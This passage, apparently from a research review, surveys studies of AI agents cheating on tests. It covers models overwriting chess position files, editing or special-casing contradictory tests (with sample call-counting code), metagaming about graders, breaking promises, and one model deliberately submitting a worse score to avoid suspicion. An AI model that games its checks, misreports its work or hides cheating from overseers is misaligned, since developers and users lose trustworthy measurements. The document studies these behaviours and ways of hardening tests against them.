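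Another reply is that blind search finds only short exploits. A single deletion can remove a feature, and Schulte and colleagues found that some of their repairs needed only one swap of two instructions. But the code o3 wrote to search the call stack took several lines that are useless on their own. Blind search would almost never find it, for the same reason that it would miss the ten-turn winning sequence in the chess example.

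Blind search can find longer exploits if the intermediate steps also raise the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved player of the video game Q\*bert that completed the first level in a particular sequence. A bug then kept the game from moving on and awarded so many points that the best known score for a program rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Completing the level already earned points, so the search was rewarded for most of the steps before it found the bug.

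The number of actions an exploit takes also depends on how much each action does. *REALab* points out that tampering that looks complicated may take only one action when a single high-level action sets off many low-level ones. A coding agent can write and run a script in one step, which makes elaborate exploits much easier to reach, with or without situational awareness.

The number of trials is a weaker objection than it seems. GenProg tests at most 400 program versions in a run of ten generations, and the assembly-code version needed about 74 runs of the test suite per repair. The tomato agents needed far more experience, a million steps or at least 10,000 episodes. o3 could produce an exploit in a single run, but it had already been trained, so it should be compared with a trained tomato agent, which also tampers without further trial and error.

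The systems still differ in how well their tampering carries over to new situations. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one square. The agents ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall. Agents this brittle would be unlikely to recognize a new kind of bucket. METR's tasks used several graders, and o3 found a way around each of them, with exploits that fitted the code it was given. Awareness might help explain that flexibility, but so might general programming skill or a habit learned from many flawed training tasks.

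## What changes when an agent's access to its tests is widened or narrowed?

AlphaZero can win at chess only by finding better moves. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems, gave language models the same goal but a much larger action space. Each model played against Stockfish by typing commands into a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. The model could use these commands to make moves, but also to read or change the files that ran the game.

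### Chess with a shell

Fortune (2025) reports that many of the models cheated. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to cheat, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when the researchers' prompts encouraged it.

The game kept the current position in a text file. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the log of one o1-preview run. The model reasoned that a direct approach might not be enough against a powerful engine, and it replaced the contents of the file with a position in which Black, its own side, was winning easily. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, explains why this worked: Stockfish resigned if it rated its own position 500 centipawns behind, which is the value of five pawns. The causal path ran

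command → position file → Stockfish's evaluation → resignation.

Unlike AlphaZero, o1-preview could write any position it liked.

Overwriting the position is test tampering because it changes what the game measures. Replacing Stockfish with something weaker, as some models did, is tampering for the same reason. Other models queried a second copy of Stockfish for moves, which is reward hacking without tampering because it leaves the game and its result intact.

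López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that only OpenAI's model won by breaking the rules, in 6 percent of games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two thirds of the time when the prompt described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". They had the same shell with both prompts, so a wide action space was not enough to make them cheat.

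Removing shell access doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from cheating. Phan and colleagues disabled shell commands and web browsing in CheatBench's board games, but Grok 4.7 still used the remaining tools to cheat in every episode. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 87 percent of its chess games even with "Don't cheat!" added to the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same opportunities but never cheated in these games.

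### Putting a price on honest help

In a short project for the research training program MATS, Gerson and Aditya adapted Palisade's experiment to study why models cheat. The models had a shell and played either chess or tic-tac-toe against an opponent they could not beat unaided. The tic-tac-toe board was 6×6, and four in a row won. In that game, models gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss.

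Each model first read the game's code and played a practice game, which gave it a chance to notice the exploits and learn how strong the opponent was. In the official game, the model could buy an optimal move, called a hint, for *h* points. A win with one hint earned 10 − *h* points, which is better than losing only if *h* is less than 11.

Gerson and Aditya ran 20 games at each point penalty for a hint and recorded whether the model asked for a hint or tried to cheat first. As the penalty rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro asked for fewer hints and cheated more, roughly linearly. At 11 points, they almost never asked for a hint. Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Less capable models, such as o3-mini and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, often asked for a hint even when the penalty made winning worth no more than losing.

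Gerson and Aditya describe the stronger models as weighing gains against losses, but points alone can't explain their choices. A successful hack earns the full 10 points, so a model that only maximized points and expected its hack to work would never give up points for a hint. Something else must have made these models take hints when doing so lost them few points, perhaps a reluctance to cheat learned in training, or doubt that the hack would work. Gerson and Aditya don't claim to have established the models' motives.

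Gerson and Aditya also looked for individual actions that made cheating more likely. They took a recorded game and had o3 continue it 20 times from just before an action and 20 times from just after it. In the games they examined, o3 cheated more often after it had tried to read the opponent's source code. The attempt only produced an error message, so o3 had learned no new exploit from the code, and they can't explain why it then cheated more. They repeated the procedure for only four games, and GPT-5 did not show the effect.

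The agents in these games always had access to the files that determined the result. Measuring the effect of access requires giving the same agent the same task with different permissions.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared wider and narrower test access on programming tasks. Its tasks came from two existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. No correct program could then pass, so any pass counted as cheating.

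They made the tasks impossible in two ways. A one-off change alters the expected output of a single test. In the sorting task from earlier, `test.py` might demand that `[3, 1, 2]` become `[1, 3, 2]`. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it:

```python
cases = [([3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3]),
         ([3, 1, 2], [1, 3, 2]),
         ([5, 5, 1], [1, 5, 5])]
```

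Simple special-casing can pass the one-off version but not this one, because the same input needs two different answers. A function that counts how often it has run can still pass:

```python
calls = 0

def sort_list(x):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return [1, 3, 2] if calls == 2 else sorted(x)
```

Zhong and colleagues found models doing this. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, added a call counter to a database program so that it would give a different answer the second time it was called. Other models edited the tests, wrote special cases, or redefined equality so that a wrong value would match. Call counting belongs with special-casing because it leaves the grader intact, but redefining equality is tampering, as it was when o3 did it.

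Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks where both the official repair and an empty repair failed the altered tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. They also used 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, without this check because the benchmark has no standard solutions. They tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

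In the main experiment, the agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods, each in more than 14 percent of cases.

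### Writable, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues then restricted access on the SWE-bench tasks. The middle column of this table applies each setting to the sorting example.

| Access to the tests | Exploits still open | Effect in ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writable | Editing `test.py`, redefining equality, counting calls, special-casing | Frequent cheating |
| Read-only | All of these except editing `test.py` | No successful test edits, but other cheating continued; honest scores stayed high |
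| Hidden | Redefining equality without seeing the tests | Cheating fell to almost zero; honest scores also fell |

Making the tests read-only worked best on models that relied on editing them, such as Claude Opus 4.1. It did not stop models from special-casing the tests or tampering by redefining equality.

Hiding the tests had a larger effect, but it stops the agent from both editing the tests and seeing the wrong answer it would have to produce. The near-zero rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of limiting the agent's actions alone. It supports METR's suggestion that seeing the scoring function contributed to the 43-fold gap between its two task collections. Honest scores fell because tests also help an agent work out what a vague bug report requires.

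Zhong and colleagues found that the few passes with hidden tests came mostly from solutions that had generalized to accommodate unexpected tests, rather than from deliberate exploits. For example, a program might accept both an old and a new name for a setting in case a test used either.

Models can cheat often even without file access. In the simplest version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, the model has no tools. It sees the tests in its prompt and can only send back code. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all forbidding changes to the tests, on the conflicting tasks. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 percent of tasks, and GPT-5 reached 92 percent. The strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, reduced GPT-5's rate to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

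The loosest prompt asked for a function that both met the specification and passed every test. This was impossible, so a model that favored the tests was following part of its instructions. But the rates stayed above 85 percent under the second prompt, which dropped the demand to pass the tests. Phan and colleagues also object that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the tests and say so openly, which a user might welcome. ImpossibleBench counts such a repair as cheating.

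Letting agents end a SWE-bench task by asking for a person to intervene also reduced cheating. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option gave agents more actions, so the number of actions matters less than what those actions give access to and whether any of them is an acceptable alternative to cheating.

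### Newer models with editable tests

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks to three more recent models. Each agent could edit the file containing the tests and submit up to three times.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Overall cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
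| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Every one of these passes was special-casing. No cheating run ended with an edited test file or a change to the testing software. Simple special-casing could not pass the conflicting tasks, but rewriting one line of `test.py` would have. No model passed any of them in 240 attempts. Sonnet often special-cased, but none of these agents successfully tampered with the tests, even though they had easy access to them.

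That differs from the older Claude models in ImpossibleBench, which mostly edited tests. Anthropic may have trained the newer models not to edit them, but the tasks also differ. The older figures on cheating methods come from SWE-bench, where projects contain many files and the models cheated much more overall.

Sonnet's cheating was easy to reduce. Ghosh added one sentence to the prompt and repeated the same 60 one-off tasks:

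- With the original prompt, Sonnet cheated on 22 tasks.
- A notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript reduced this to 8.
- A notice that a person would review the work reduced it to 6, as did "This session is recorded."
- An instruction not to special-case the tests reduced it to 1.

Sonnet did just as well on the original, solvable tasks with these sentences in the prompt as without them. Access to the tests was the same throughout, so the prompt alone caused the large drop.

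An agent that can read its tests can cheat without running them. In 16 of 55 cheating runs, the agent read `test.py`, noticed the strange answer, and wrote the special case into its first version of the program before running any tests. Repeated failure didn't predict cheating in these runs, whereas Gerson and Aditya found that models cheated more after they had tried and failed. An agent can recognize the difficulty at once when a contest problem has a visible wrong answer, but it may have to lose to a strong opponent before it recognizes how hard that task is.

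### Open and hardened workspaces

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses tasks that can be completed honestly, rather than impossible ones. They include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged files. In the open version, grading scripts and leftover information are near the files the agent needs, as in many public benchmarks.

In one task, an agent has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight tool calls. o3 listed the files in the task folder, found an index that contained the answers, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder that held the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

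Thaman compared the open workspace with a hardened one across 13 models. The hardened version combined four measures, which he also tested one at a time:

| Workspace | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Open | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Checks on every step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files within the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the workspace, with protected files and strict output checks | 3.8% |
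| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate barely changed, at 83.2 percent in the open workspace and 82.8 percent in the hardened one. Hardening therefore didn't cause the drop in performance that hiding tests caused in ImpossibleBench, probably because it removed answers and graders but left everything needed to solve the task honestly.

If the four measures worked independently, each would remove its own share of the exploits that the others missed. The expected rate would be

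6.5 × (5.2/6.5) × (4.4/6.5) × (4.1/6.5) × (3.8/6.5) ≈ 1.3 percent.

The observed 0.8 percent is a little lower, which suggests that the measures mostly stop different exploits. Step checks and strict output checks make the grader more complete rather than restricting the agent's actions. Limiting the files tests the effect of access most directly, and by itself it removed 37 percent of the exploits.

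Tampering made up 19 percent of these exploits. The most common type, at 31 percent, was sequence manipulation, in which an agent skips required steps and fakes their results. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked its submission, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Leaked answers made up another 24 percent. A read-only grader would not have stopped sequence manipulation or the use of leaked answers.

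Cheating rates also rose when Thaman made the tasks harder to do honestly but left the available exploits unchanged. o3's rate went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8 percent. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This may be because those tasks could not be solved honestly at any difficulty, and the code in harder tasks was more difficult to understand well enough to cheat.

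### Language models with only four moves

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026) covers the opposite case, in which a capable language model has very few actions available. The researchers converted Leike and colleagues' small grids into text characters, and at each step the model read the grid and chose up, down, left or right. It had no shell, no files and no way to submit code.

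The first tests used four models without further training, including GPT-5-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompt didn't mention a goal or a reward, but the grid computed a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

In the supervisor grid described earlier, the hidden score always deducts 30 points for taking the shortcut, while the visible reward deducts them only when the supervisor is present. Over 100 episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in visible reward and 13.39 in hidden score. The difference of 14.70 per episode adds up to 1,470 points, or 49 unpunished shortcuts. But this is weak evidence of reward hacking, because GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. It had no information about the penalty and was probably taking the shortest route to the goal.

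The training results are stronger. The researchers trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. A model that always took the shortcut would lose 30 points in the supervised half of its episodes, so its visible reward would average below 30. The largest model must therefore have learned to go the long way under supervision and take the shortcut otherwise, much as A2C and Rainbow did in 2017.

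The second grid is a boat race around a small circuit, with a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and a hidden score for progress around the track. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 in visible reward and a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which was not trained on the grid, completed laps and earned almost the same visible reward, 24.07, but a hidden score of 48.42.

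Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when its prompt included the goal of completing laps. Without the goal, its visible reward was −19.94, so it had not been exploiting the reward. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the model had been confused about the task than that stating the goal stops reward hacking. The researchers did not report the same test on the trained models, which clearly exploited the reward by moving back and forth.

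In these two grids, the models had no action that could alter the reward, so tampering was impossible. The other kind of reward hacking remained because the rewards were incomplete. One didn't penalize shortcuts when the supervisor was away, and the other was given for crossing an arrow, even without completing a lap. Removing more actions would have solved either problem only if it made the exploit impossible, as a rule against reversing would in the boat race.

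An agent with only four moves can still tamper with its measurement if one of those moves affects it. In the tomato grid, where stepping into the bucket makes every plant look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in visible reward and 3.41 in hidden score. It had no information about the reward, so it may have entered the bucket square without aiming to raise its score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, so it gained nothing from the bucket. Restricting an agent to a short list of actions prevents tampering only when none of those actions can affect the grader, as in AlphaZero's case.

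## What does situational awareness add?

An agent that can reach its grader still has to find a way to exploit it. Blind search can find short exploits, as GenProg did, but long ones are harder to find this way.

### Finding a ten-step exploit

Suppose an exploit takes ten specific steps, with 50 options at each step. The number of possible sequences is

50¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁶,

or about 10¹⁷. At a million attempts per second, a blind search would need about 3,100 years to try them all. If every correct step raised the score, the search could settle one step at a time and would need at most 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. But half an exploit usually earns nothing.

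A system that has learned how people write software gives some of the 50 options a higher probability than others. If it gives each correct step a probability of one half, it produces the whole sequence about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about once in three attempts. A system that has also learned how test suites work, and can already identify the trick that defeats this one, can try that trick immediately.

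Nearly all of this saving comes from programming skill, which is enough in the sorting task to write the line that alters the timer. Situational awareness adds the knowledge that the timer produces the agent's own score. That gives the agent a reason to write the line, though it doesn't make the line easier to write.

An agent that knows what the designer wants has a reason not to tamper with the tests. If it also knows that it is being trained or tested, it might be more likely to tamper because it concludes that nobody will be harmed, or less likely because it concludes that somebody is watching. Situational awareness can also save the agent some search, because an agent that expects a hidden grader knows to look for one.

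Agents also cheat when they can't see how the grader works. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes tasks made of two to seven linked steps, and exploit rates jump when a task reaches five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't access, such as a hidden dataset. Thaman suggests that agents become more likely to take shortcuts at that point because they can no longer check their own work. Longer tasks are also harder, which may account for part of the jump.

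### Metagaming during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI measured how often models reason about their graders. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. An agent is metagaming if it wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, even if it is wrong about those tests.

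The researchers studied checkpoints of o3, copies of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. This training was aimed at improving o3's abilities and came before any safety training. An automatic monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and flagged metagaming. The flagged share rose during training, both in tests of honesty and similar traits and in OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering work.

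The rate at which o3 explicitly recognized that a scenario was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in the alignment tests. It stayed at zero in the engineering tests, even though o3 came to think more about how its work there would be scored.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in metagaming. In a scenario where the model was under pressure to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI notes that the model did not become significantly better at telling real use from evaluations when asked directly. Training may therefore have changed how readily the model thought about oversight more than its ability to recognize an evaluation.

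Metagaming is common in some coding tests but very rare in ordinary coding. One test gives the agent an impossible software task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. The late checkpoint metagamed in 62.1 percent of samples, and the released version of o3 did so in 58.3 percent. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, about 0.01 percent of conversations contained metagaming that the monitor flagged and people confirmed. The Codex sample involved different models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a strange task probably prompts much more of this reasoning than a normal one.

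Over the same period of training, OpenAI observed that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training tasks. Reasoning about graders therefore increased without a matching increase in observed successful cheating, though failed attempts and undetected cheating could have increased. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in an evaluation much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

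In two other tests, metagaming and misbehavior changed together between the late checkpoint and the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI had given o3 further training in between, including safety training, so these figures don't show that one change caused the other. The drop in the first row could also mean that o3 had stopped writing such thoughts down.

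### Following a hint about the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of whether a model acts on what it knows about the grader or on what it knows people want. The model receives an instruction to output one kind of number, along with a stray field hinting that the other kind earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

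The model responded to what the hint meant. As training went on, it increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", where a higher number is bad. It even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable.

The model still sometimes followed the hint after being told explicitly that this was unwanted, or warned that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff. Knowing what the designer wanted was not enough to make this checkpoint do it, although printing the wrong kind of number is very different from tampering with a test.

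### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acted. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on the models' behavior, in the July 2026 experiment described earlier.

They began with features of Python style that don't affect whether a program works. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The procedure had four steps:

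1. A language model wrote about 4,600 invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers comprehensions. It wrote another 4,600 in which users prefer loops.
2. One copy of the model under study trained on both sets.
3. A second copy trained on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers counted comprehensions.

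None of the documents described an AI model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If *R* is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both.

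The opposing preference is there because, in early trials, a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and write comprehensions to please them. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the preferences in the prompt, but this worked less well because models suspected a test. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a short tag encouraging it to think about the task's purpose, it sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points. Suspecting a test can evidently push a model away from what it thinks the grader wants.

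To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned the same way.

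### How o3 responded to the new beliefs

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whichever party the grader opposed. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on longer exercises in which the model works as an agent, where the estimated probability of any growth was 60 to 81 percent, depending on the opposing party. Of the 14 tasks, these longer exercises are the most similar to the ordinary work in which agents tamper with tests.

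A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. To finish a coding task, the agent needed an editing tool that it could access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

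| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the agent could falsify an airline's safety records.

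The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after it learned that the grader rewards finishing, possibly because it already assumed that graders reward finished work. Nearly all the difference in how often it broke its promise came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the growing gap. Because the late checkpoint mentioned the invented facts more often in its reasoning, they repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled those facts correctly. The average gap still very probably grew, although few answers from the early checkpoint qualified. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

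Implanted beliefs may also affect behavior less than a model's answers suggest. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model trained on synthetic documents kept answering that reward hacking was compatible with good behavior, even under hostile questioning. Yet this belief did not prevent the wider misbehavior that can follow when a model learns to hack, while training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented it. If a model repeats a belief without acting on it, the gaps would be smaller. That could hide an effect of beliefs about the grader, but it would not readily produce a difference as large as 87 against 9 percent.

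### Two models that learned to edit tests

Neither using comprehensions nor breaking promises alters the grader. The experiment's closest evidence on tampering comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. Both had learned to cheat by editing their test files.

Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the grader's preference for or against comprehensions. After the belief training, they also gave the models a coding task with three correct tests and one that contradicted them.

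| Model | Average gap in the grader's favor | Edited the test file |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, after learning to hack | 86 points | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5, after learning to hack | 15 points | 13% |

Learning to hack made both models more responsive to what they believed the grader preferred. But the model that responded by far the most strongly edited its tests no more often than the original did. It mostly special-cased instead, and passed the contradictory test in 39 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for the original. The model that edited its tests most had a fairly weak response to the grader's preferences. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but in these two, a stronger response to the grader's preferences did not come with more tampering.

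The models became more responsive to the grader after Redwood trained them to hack. In this case, learning to cheat appears to have increased their attention to the grader, rather than awareness causing the cheating.

A direct test would implant beliefs about whether the grader notices edited test files and then count the edits. Højmark and colleagues didn't run one, but they did measure how often the two o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files when given a shell. In tasks designed to reveal interest in rewards, the checkpoints did so in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, the late one more often. In one example, a model found a hidden `grader.py` that checked for a particular piece of code, so the model added that code to its answer, although it had nothing to do with the task. The model did not edit the grader.

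Anthropic has intervened on a model's internal workings instead of its beliefs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones. Steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. The lower reward could reflect less cheating, worse honest work or both.

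### What cheating agents write about their shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts and examined what the agents wrote about their own cheating. In one task, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and each entity has its own hidden offset. The same entities appear in both the training data and the public test.

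The measured features account for about 40 percent of the variation in the numbers, the offsets for another 40 percent, and noise for 20 percent. An honest prediction from the features therefore leaves at least 60 percent of the variation unexplained. An agent that averages an entity's four training rows captures the offset too, and leaves only about

20 + 20/4 = 25 percent.

The trick doesn't work on a hidden test with new entities. The shortcuts are in the data and the grader is read-only, so the benchmark measures reward hacking that doesn't involve tampering.

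Two language models judged the runs, and both classified the same 681 of 1,258 as reward hacking. A third then sorted those 681 by what the agent had written:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only general concerns, such as overfitting | 225 | 33.0% |
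| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The first two rows total 404 runs, or 59.3 percent, but they aren't equally good evidence that the agent knew it was cheating. An agent that proudly reports using each entity's average may consider that good modeling. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9 percent of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 34.7 percent of its hacking runs but still submitted the result.

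The analysis also has no comparison with honest runs. An agent that noticed the shortcut and declined to use it would have been just as aware, so the 59.3 percent can't show whether awareness makes cheating more likely.

The prompts give better evidence about agents' knowledge of what the designer wants. In half of the runs, the instructions added that a score gained through leaked data or overlapping entities would not count as a success. With this rule, the average rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 was the main exception, falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. Prasad and colleagues also compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent cheated both with and without the rule. The agent called its method invalid in 9.7 percent of the runs without the rule and 26.5 percent of those with it, so the rule made some agents more candid about a shortcut they still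 submitted.

### Cheating without writing about it

Many models cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for exploiting a shortcut while writing a plausible explanation that conceals it. When a question has only a few possible answers, a model can also earn rewards by guessing, with no relevant reasoning to write down.

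According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal their intent when a hack takes many steps of reasoning and exploration, but frequently leave it out when the hack is more direct. This fits the ten-step calculation, since a model has to plan a long exploit somewhere and the chain of thought is a convenient place to do it. It also means collections of incriminating reasoning will overrepresent elaborate exploits.

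A model may be aware of a grader without mentioning it. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. But a model that doesn't mention grading may also have nothing to conceal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped purely out of habit.

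### Does awareness cause tampering or make it easier?

If awareness causes tampering, changing a model's beliefs about its grader should change whether it tampers, even when its skill and access stay the same. The closest evidence is the promise experiment, in which copies of the same checkpoint, with the same tools, mostly broke or mostly kept a promise depending on what they believed the grader rewarded. No comparable result exists for edited tests or altered timers.

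Alternatively, awareness may only make exploits quicker to find and mean that a model using them knows it is acting against someone's wishes. This view fits more of the evidence. The tomato-watering agents tampered without awareness, o3's metagaming grew without a visible rise in successful hacking, and the model most responsive to its grader rarely edited its tests. However, the ten-step calculation supports only part of this view, because most of the speed comes from programming skill.

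The word "only" is also too strong. In the promise experiment, the model's beliefs about the grader affected what it chose to do with a tool it already had. A model that tends to please its grader may therefore use or refuse an exploit depending on what it thinks the grader rewards. This means awareness can also reduce cheating, which is probably why Claude Sonnet 5.5 special-cased less often when Ghosh added notices about reviewers.

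Situational awareness can also help a model hide what it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Blind search could also produce an imperfect score, but it would not select one to avoid suspicion.

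The tomato-watering agents knew of no wishes to violate, whereas o3's ten "no" answers to METR show that it could at least recognize, when asked, that its exploits conflicted with people's wishes. But a model can know how a grader works and still see nothing wrong with exploiting it, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it asked models about their own cheating.

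## Could training on flawed tasks be the real cause?

Not every agent that has access to a grader and understands what it rewards will tamper. People who did METR's tasks had the same access and understanding, and they almost never cheated the way the models did. The best current models cheat in only a few percent of Gray Swan's scenarios. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 programming problems with one faulty test and showed it a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Claude reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

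Access and awareness together are therefore not sufficient for tampering. A rival explanation is that agents tamper because earlier training rewarded it. Coding agents have trained on many tasks where cheating was rewarded, whereas AlphaZero's training never rewarded tampering.

The claim about coding agents is well supported, at least for one developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, so not all of these environments rewarded cheating. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

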